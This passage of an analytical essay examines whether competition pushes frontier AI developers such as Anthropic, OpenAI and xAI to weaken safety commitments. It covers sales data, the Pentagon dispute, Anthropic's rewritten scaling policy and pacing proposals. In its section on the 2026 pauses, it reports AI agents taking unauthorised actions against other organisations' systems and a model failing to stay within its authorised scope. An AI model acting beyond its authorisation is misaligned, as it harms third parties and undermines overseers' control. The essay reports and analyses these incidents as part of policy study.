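Of these two companies, the one with the better safety grade gained share. With safety scores held at their 2026 values, the shift in sales since 2025 raises the companies' sales-weighted average score by 0.11 to 0.14 points on the four-point scale. This change is the selection term of the Price equation, which the evolutionary argument predicts would be negative. The scores are too imprecise for the size of the change to mean much.

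But caution may still have reduced Anthropic's sales. Suppose a developer's superior model would let it double its sales in a year, but an extra month of testing cuts that growth from 100 percent to 90 percent. A rival with a weaker model skips the extra testing and grows by 40 percent. The careful developer still grows faster than its rival, but it would have grown faster still without the extra testing, so its managers have a commercial reason to drop it.

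Reports on why businesses chose Claude mostly point to its quality. The Tech Portal says two releases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7, attracted customers in coding and in industries with heavy compliance duties. Buyers in those industries have good reason to want a model that follows instructions and does not make things up. As in Tsoy's model, they would be paying to avoid their own losses, so their purchases are not evidence that they would pay for tests meant to prevent a catastrophe.

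### Selling autonomy

The evolutionary argument also predicts that developers will grow faster if they let their systems do more without human approval. Anthropic's record fits this prediction much better.

Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, passed a revenue run rate of $1 billion about six months after its general release in May 2025, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. That was at least a ninth of Anthropic's total run rate at the end of the year. The $1 billion excludes usage fees from companies that build their own coding tools on Claude. Anthropic had 42 percent of business use in coding in 2025, compared with 32 percent of business use overall. *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* (Small, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources named Claude Code as one of the drivers when Anthropic's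 run rate passed $19 billion in March 2026.

These figures do not show how much of the $81 billion comes from agents, but the prospectus contains some indirect evidence. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of the increase may have come from companies giving Claude whole tasks instead of just asking it questions, though some probably came from more employees using it.

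Anthropic has a direct financial interest in making its agents more autonomous, because it charges for most of its services by usage. Customers who pay this way brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83 percent of its revenue, and EconoTimes reports that its agents use more computing power than its other products. If an agent generates $6 an hour in charges while working but spends half its time waiting for a person to approve the next step, it brings in $3 an hour. Without the waits, it would bring in $6 and do twice as much work for the customer. Both Anthropic and the customer therefore gain from removing approvals, as long as nothing goes wrong.

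This can happen at a developer with good safety grades, because the index does not grade autonomy separately. More autonomy is not always careless, since a programmer can test an agent's code and undo a bad change, but a payment or a leaked file cannot easily be undone. Sales figures do not distinguish agents that ask before every command from agents that work unsupervised overnight, so they do not measure how much risk customers accepted for convenience.

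### Investors at both ends of the ranking

Anthropic's value rose much faster than its safety score, which hardly changed. The company was worth $61.4 billion in spring 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. By May it was worth $965 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees and others. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

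The previous record belonged to SpaceX, which owns xAI and raised $75 billion in June at a value of $1.77 trillion. A few weeks later, the safety index gave xAI an F, and its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. xAI's weak safety record did not stop SpaceX from raising the money. But people who bought SpaceX shares were also investing in its rocket and satellite internet businesses, so their opinion of xAI cannot be inferred from the price.

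Investors thus financed both the top-rated developer and one of the lowest-rated within six months, which gives little evidence that they either punish or reward caution.

Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth in the index between December 2025 and July 2026. It had failed the first index in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Buyers of its models probably had little influence on the rise, since Meta can fund AI from advertising. Regulation is a more likely cause than the market, because the 2026 index reports that Meta and four other developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

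Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers or competitors. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price. They also sell it computing power, and 47 percent of its 2025 sales went through their cloud platforms, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026). Google therefore still gains something when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, so the two developers are not fully separate units of selection.

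Anthropic has also taken on large fixed costs as it has grown. By November it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due within a year, equal to 87 percent of its run rate. Some contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A year of weak sales could now push Anthropic to search for new routines, as in Nelson and Winter's model, because its bills would not shrink to match.

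Anthropic's ownership structure partly protects it from shareholder pressure for faster releases. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote management. They can still sell their shares, which would make new capital more expensive. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company has not yet had to choose between safety and faster releases while its share price was falling.

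### The Defense Department as a customer

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, dropped Anthropic as a supplier over restrictions it disliked and stopped its contractors from using Anthropic in defence work. This went further than car owners in New York, who could leave a garage that failed their cars.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer on its classified networks. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic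 Ban*.

The penalty did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth. Its run rate rose from $14 billion to more than $19 billion in the weeks around the announcement and passed $30 billion the next month. Business customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 500 to more than 1,000 between February and April. The lost contract was worth about 1 percent of the March run rate. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it applied only to Claude's use in defence contracts.

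Anthropic has also claimed that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed that estimate. The company had reason to play down the damage when it was reassuring customers in March and to emphasise it in a lawsuit. Both statements could be true, since sales that grew quickly might have grown faster without the exclusion.

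The department made the designation under two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the one that covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge did not think the law treats a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

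The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own work but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

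The larger effect may be on other developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling could discourage companies from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic could agree to every lawful use from the start, without first losing a contract itself. Developers would then be adapting without any selection between firms.

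Anthropic was also better able to withstand the loss than most developers. The former officials pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A developer with an ordinary model and few other customers might have had to give in.

### Frequent changes of leader, few new entrants

A developer that spends a few extra weeks on testing loses more business if customers quickly move to whoever has the best model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a capability index. It found that the lead on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

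Anthropic's sales kept growing through these changes in the lead, so a developer can evidently lose the lead without losing its customers. This counts against the idea that a lead of a few weeks is decisive. Some of the changes may have been too small for customers to notice, and a company that buys Claude for coding may care little about a general index. But a developer that delays a leading model by seven weeks could miss its entire time in the lead, which may matter to executives even if it matters less to buyers.

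In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the overall leaders by about three months on average. If a frontier developer holds a model back for three months, anyone may by then be able to download a similar one and remove its safeguards. The developer would then lose sales, and the delay would protect the public less than the developer hoped. The Tech Portal reports that businesses have tended to prefer closed models, which limits the threat to sales.

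The leaders can change places much more easily than a new company can join them. A well-funded start-up can raise enough to train a state-of-the-art model, but serving customers on Anthropic's scale costs far more. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts with seven suppliers totaling about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu. One supplier is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, so a competitor that trails Anthropic can still earn money by renting computers to it.

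### Why seven developers are too few for a statistical test

Seven developers appear in all three recent editions of the safety index. That is too few for a useful test of whether weaker safety goes with faster growth, even if each had reliable sales figures.

The correlation between how careful developers are and how fast they grow runs from −1, when the less careful of any two developers always grows faster, to 1, when the more careful one always does. With seven developers, it has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were −0.5, a strong tendency for less careful developers to grow faster, a researcher studying seven developers would detect it only about one time in five. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 29 developers, or about 85 if the true correlation were −0.3.

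A correlation observed among the seven companies would be just as hard to interpret. If it were 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.9. With so few companies, random drift alone could also put a careful or a careless one in the lead.

Besides safety, the developers differ in the quality of their models, their prices, country, age, mix of customers and sources of funding. A regression with those six factors and a constant would fit seven growth rates perfectly without including safety. Success may also improve a developer's safety grade, because a rich company can hire more people to test its models and write safety reports.

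More frequent figures would not solve this, because twenty monthly run rates for Anthropic still describe only one company. The developers' results are also not independent, since a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude reduces OpenAI's sales and increases Anthropic's.

The seven also exclude developers that never became large enough to rate. If investors had turned away several founders who planned long safety tests, their companies would be missing from every table of grades and sales, and the market would seem to have penalized caution less than it did. Omitting reckless developers that failed early would likewise understate how much the market penalized recklessness.

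## How AI developers changed their safety commitments under competition

Developers' policies show how they react to one another, although sales figures for so few companies cannot show whether caution hurts a company in the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a careless rival would affect their own safeguards. In 2026, both also held back some of their work, even though doing so hurt them.

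Most of these rules appear in frontier safety frameworks, which developers adopt voluntarily. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards a developer needs once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow within a few months. OpenAI states in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's. Companies can therefore spread precautions by copying each other, as well as remove them.

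### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as either death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High-level model. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards during development as well.

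One clause deals with a rival that releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

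OpenAI reasons that another developer's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can download a model without safeguards that helps with biological weapons, restricting OpenAI's model stops only people who would not have looked elsewhere.

The second condition is weak because several developers could each add a small amount of risk. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 to 3 percent, and a model released under OpenAI's relaxed requirements would raise it to 3.1 percent. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small. If four developers, including OpenAI, each add 0.1 percentage points on the same reasoning, the chance reaches 3.4 percent.

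The last condition prevents two developers from undercutting each other, since neither may offer less protection than the other. But it also lets every company with such a clause lower its protections toward the level of the least careful developer. On an invented scale of protection, a developer at 10 could drop to 5 after a rival releases a model at 4, and every other company with the clause could do the same.

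Even when OpenAI does not use the clause, its reviews of releases consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, conducts these reviews.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that after a rival's careless release "we may adjust our requirements". Critics singled out this line for criticism, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The clause only permits a change, but shorter reviews would mean that OpenAI had already changed its safety practices.

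OpenAI's clause is less likely to ever apply in a small industry. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of a careless release in a given year, the chance of at least one is 10 percent with one rival and 34 percent with four. OpenAI could also confirm more easily what one or two companies had done. But a company some months behind the frontier can also trigger the clause once its model reaches the High level, and if it publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back.

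### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME it had not seemed sensible "to make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

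Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

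Anthropic's leaders changed the rule because of what they expected competition to do, a process that Hodgson and Knudsen call vicarious selection. They were not reacting to business lost because of a pause, and the company was gaining on OpenAI in sales at the time.

#### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in some circumstances, all of which depend on its rivals. The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

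| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
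| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or keeps its precautions secret. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

Having fewer rivals makes both kinds of delay more likely. If Anthropic had a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each competitor's safeguards, independently of the others, its chance of meeting the second condition would be 70 percent with one competitor but only 24 percent with four. A clear lead is also easier to hold over one company than over four. On Epoch AI's capability index, a different company has taken the lead about every seven weeks.

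#### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the company. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 and attributes it mainly to flaws in the old policy's design.

The next level of safeguards would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or an equally drastic shift of effort into security. This prospect also gave staff who assessed risks a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding would severely disrupt the company.

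Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that stops work during this period of uncertainty will look alarmist, and that its rivals may find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

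Karnofsky denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all players would do better if they all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. This does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also gain when another holds back. The comparison fails only if some company would rather race than have everyone pause. If a company near the frontier has this preference, the others will not persuade it to pause by promising to do the same, even if there are only a few of them.

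Williams and Freund add that the old promise was always conditional. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI published a similar clause six months later, but the timing alone does not prove that it copied Anthropic.

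#### The case against it

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They expect less alarm over a report that admits to a high risk but justifies the release. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new disclosure policies, which include publishing an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months.

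The rewrite weakened other commitments besides the pledge. Security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy removes that threshold, and the next one is much higher.

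Williams and Freund were nevertheless fairly positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have kept, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Other outsiders reacted more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

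These reactions matter more in a small industry. Many of the other frameworks follow Anthropic's, so one company's retreat could affect most of the field. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single developer could slow down without regulators' help. When two of a handful of leaders say this in public, the others have little reason to expect anyone to slow down first.

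The evolutionary argument requires developers' routines to persist, but the policy has changed often. Anthropic issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months or so. In May 2025, the month a security standard first applied to one of its models, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers in question did not call for protection against them. The safeguards have lasted longer than the promises around them. Anthropic has kept its May 2025 protections against chemical and biological misuse, and version 3.0 commits it to maintaining them whatever its rivals do. Selection could therefore act more easily on the safeguards in daily use than on the wording of the policy.

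### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI held back some of its work. Its agents had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

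OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

OpenAI's framework seems to have influenced its decision to slow work on Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra as the framework required, perhaps the first time a frontier developer had agreed to slow one of its own models over cyber risks. Some training and testing continued under OpenAI's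 strictest security controls, while many other tasks remained paused.

According to its later post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models later that month, after its agents took further unauthorised actions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. At the end of August, Anthropic had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

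These decisions are evidence that competition does not always force developers to carry on. They are weaker evidence about whether developers will take precautions that mainly benefit the public, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. An agent that exceeds its instructions can expose its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and business customers will not want to give it access to their systems.

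#### Did rivals gain?

OpenAI continued its research and its work on customer products during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Customers could still buy the same models, so the pause would lose OpenAI business only if it delayed the next model. Two weeks is less than a third of the average time between changes of leader on Epoch AI's index. The shelved release could lose OpenAI more business, since customers might otherwise have been using the new model from October.

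Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between April and July, then rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, so its growth slowed while OpenAI was holding back. Anthropic may still have gained, since it had paused some training itself and its growth might have slowed more if OpenAI had not held back. But the sales figures show no rush of customers away from OpenAI.

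The small number of developers probably made the August pauses easier. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar behaviour by their own models, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI's incident had set off a broader shift in thinking across the leading companies. A developer risks less by pausing if its main rivals have the same problem. With fifty developers, some would probably have had no incident and so no reason to slow down.

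### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

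Anthropic said it dropped the pledge in February because one developer cannot safely stop alone. Amodei's essay addresses this problem by proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

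The evaluators do not slow any developer down, but they could make a later agreement on speed more credible by making progress harder to hide, as Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. Because there are few leading developers, one offer and one reply were enough to cover the two with the largest sales of AI models. In an industry with more developers, the same two promises would not cover most of the competition.

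Anthropic could also propose restraint more credibly than a company that was falling behind. Karnofsky had argued in February that the leader of a race is often the most credible person to offer a draw. When a trailing company asks everyone to slow down, rivals can suspect that it wants time to catch up.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The industry may not need an agreement if every developer voluntarily delays its dangerous models, as he suggests Meta did. But a company has less reason to delay when doing so would put it alone at a disadvantage and mostly benefit others.

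One major developer's refusal to slow down also matters more when there are only a few developers. If all but one of fifty equal developers agreed to slow down, the agreement would cover 98 percent of the industry. With five developers, it would cover 80 percent, and the one that refused could use the slowdown to overtake the others.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that the accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

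The accord was easier to arrange because there were few leading American developers, and six signatures covered most of them. Audits were also easier for them to accept than a speed limit. An audit costs each company money but lets it keep its position, while a speed limit could let rivals outside the agreement catch up, including the Chinese developers, who did not sign.

### What antitrust law allows

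American antitrust law allows a developer to slow down on its own. The main obstacle to developers slowing down together is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

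A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output. If five developers all hold back their next models for six months, customers must use older models for longer, and each developer faces less pressure to cut prices. Authorities are suspicious of such agreements because sellers can profit from them. In the Cournot experiments, sellers raised their profits by producing less together.

A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors may not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. A pause that applied only to models that failed an agreed safety test might do better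 in court, since developers could still compete with all their other products.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even a small chance of legal action could discourage useful cooperation. He names four concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. The table applies them to some of the forms of collaboration he describes.

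| Form of collaboration | Possible benefit | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Finds dangers that one company might miss | Low, if testers do not learn about prices or release plans |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Prevents repeated mistakes | Low, if reports stick to safety |
| Setting technical standards | Raises the minimum level of safety | Moderate, if the standards keep out smaller companies |
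| Sharing computing power for safety work | Makes intensive tests affordable | Moderate, if it reveals companies' capacity or costs |
| Pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold | Gives everyone time to investigate | High, because it limits output |

Developers have already tried some of the safer forms of cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information.

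In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project whose values it shares comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. If the two companies agreed to this, they would remove one of only a few competitors from the market, which is the kind of result antitrust law exists to prevent.

Developers have legally safer ways to pursue a slowdown. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, so they can jointly ask the government to impose one. Each can also adopt its own precautions without an agreement. The law is less clear on public promises. An executive who offers to slow down if rivals do the same could appear to be inviting them into an illegal agreement, even if the executives never meet.

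Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead suggests that the regulators publish such guidance, or that Congress pass protections modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers.

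The law is strictest about joint pauses in concentrated industries, where they would work best. If all five frontier developers stopped developing new models, they could make the frontier safer, but customers would have nowhere else to go for a better model. In an industry of fifty companies, customers could respond to a pause by five of them by buying from the other forty-five, so the pause would do little harm to competition and little for safety.

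### Protection for incumbents

Some critics object to pacing because it could benefit incumbent firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect these firms and their rents, the extra profits that come from facing little competition.

An agreement could protect incumbents in at least two ways. First, fixed costs would take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10 percent for a start-up with sales of $100 million. Second, a slowdown could save the leaders money. They now spend heavily on new models partly because their rivals do, so if all of them trained less often, each could sell its existing models for longer.

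But a speed limit can also hurt the leaders by exposing them to more competition. If it applies only at the frontier, smaller developers can keep improving until they catch up, as the trailing firm does under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Requiring a licence to train any large model would be more likely to keep newcomers out.

Anthropic recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. An incumbent that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for that, though the recommendation doesn't put Anthropic at any disadvantage until a government writes the rules.

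The accord fits the critics' description better than a limit on the pace of frontier development would, because it doesn't threaten the leaders' positions and requires audits that large companies can easily afford. For now, it does not disadvantage companies that have not signed. That would change if governments or large customers bought only from developers that pass the same audits.
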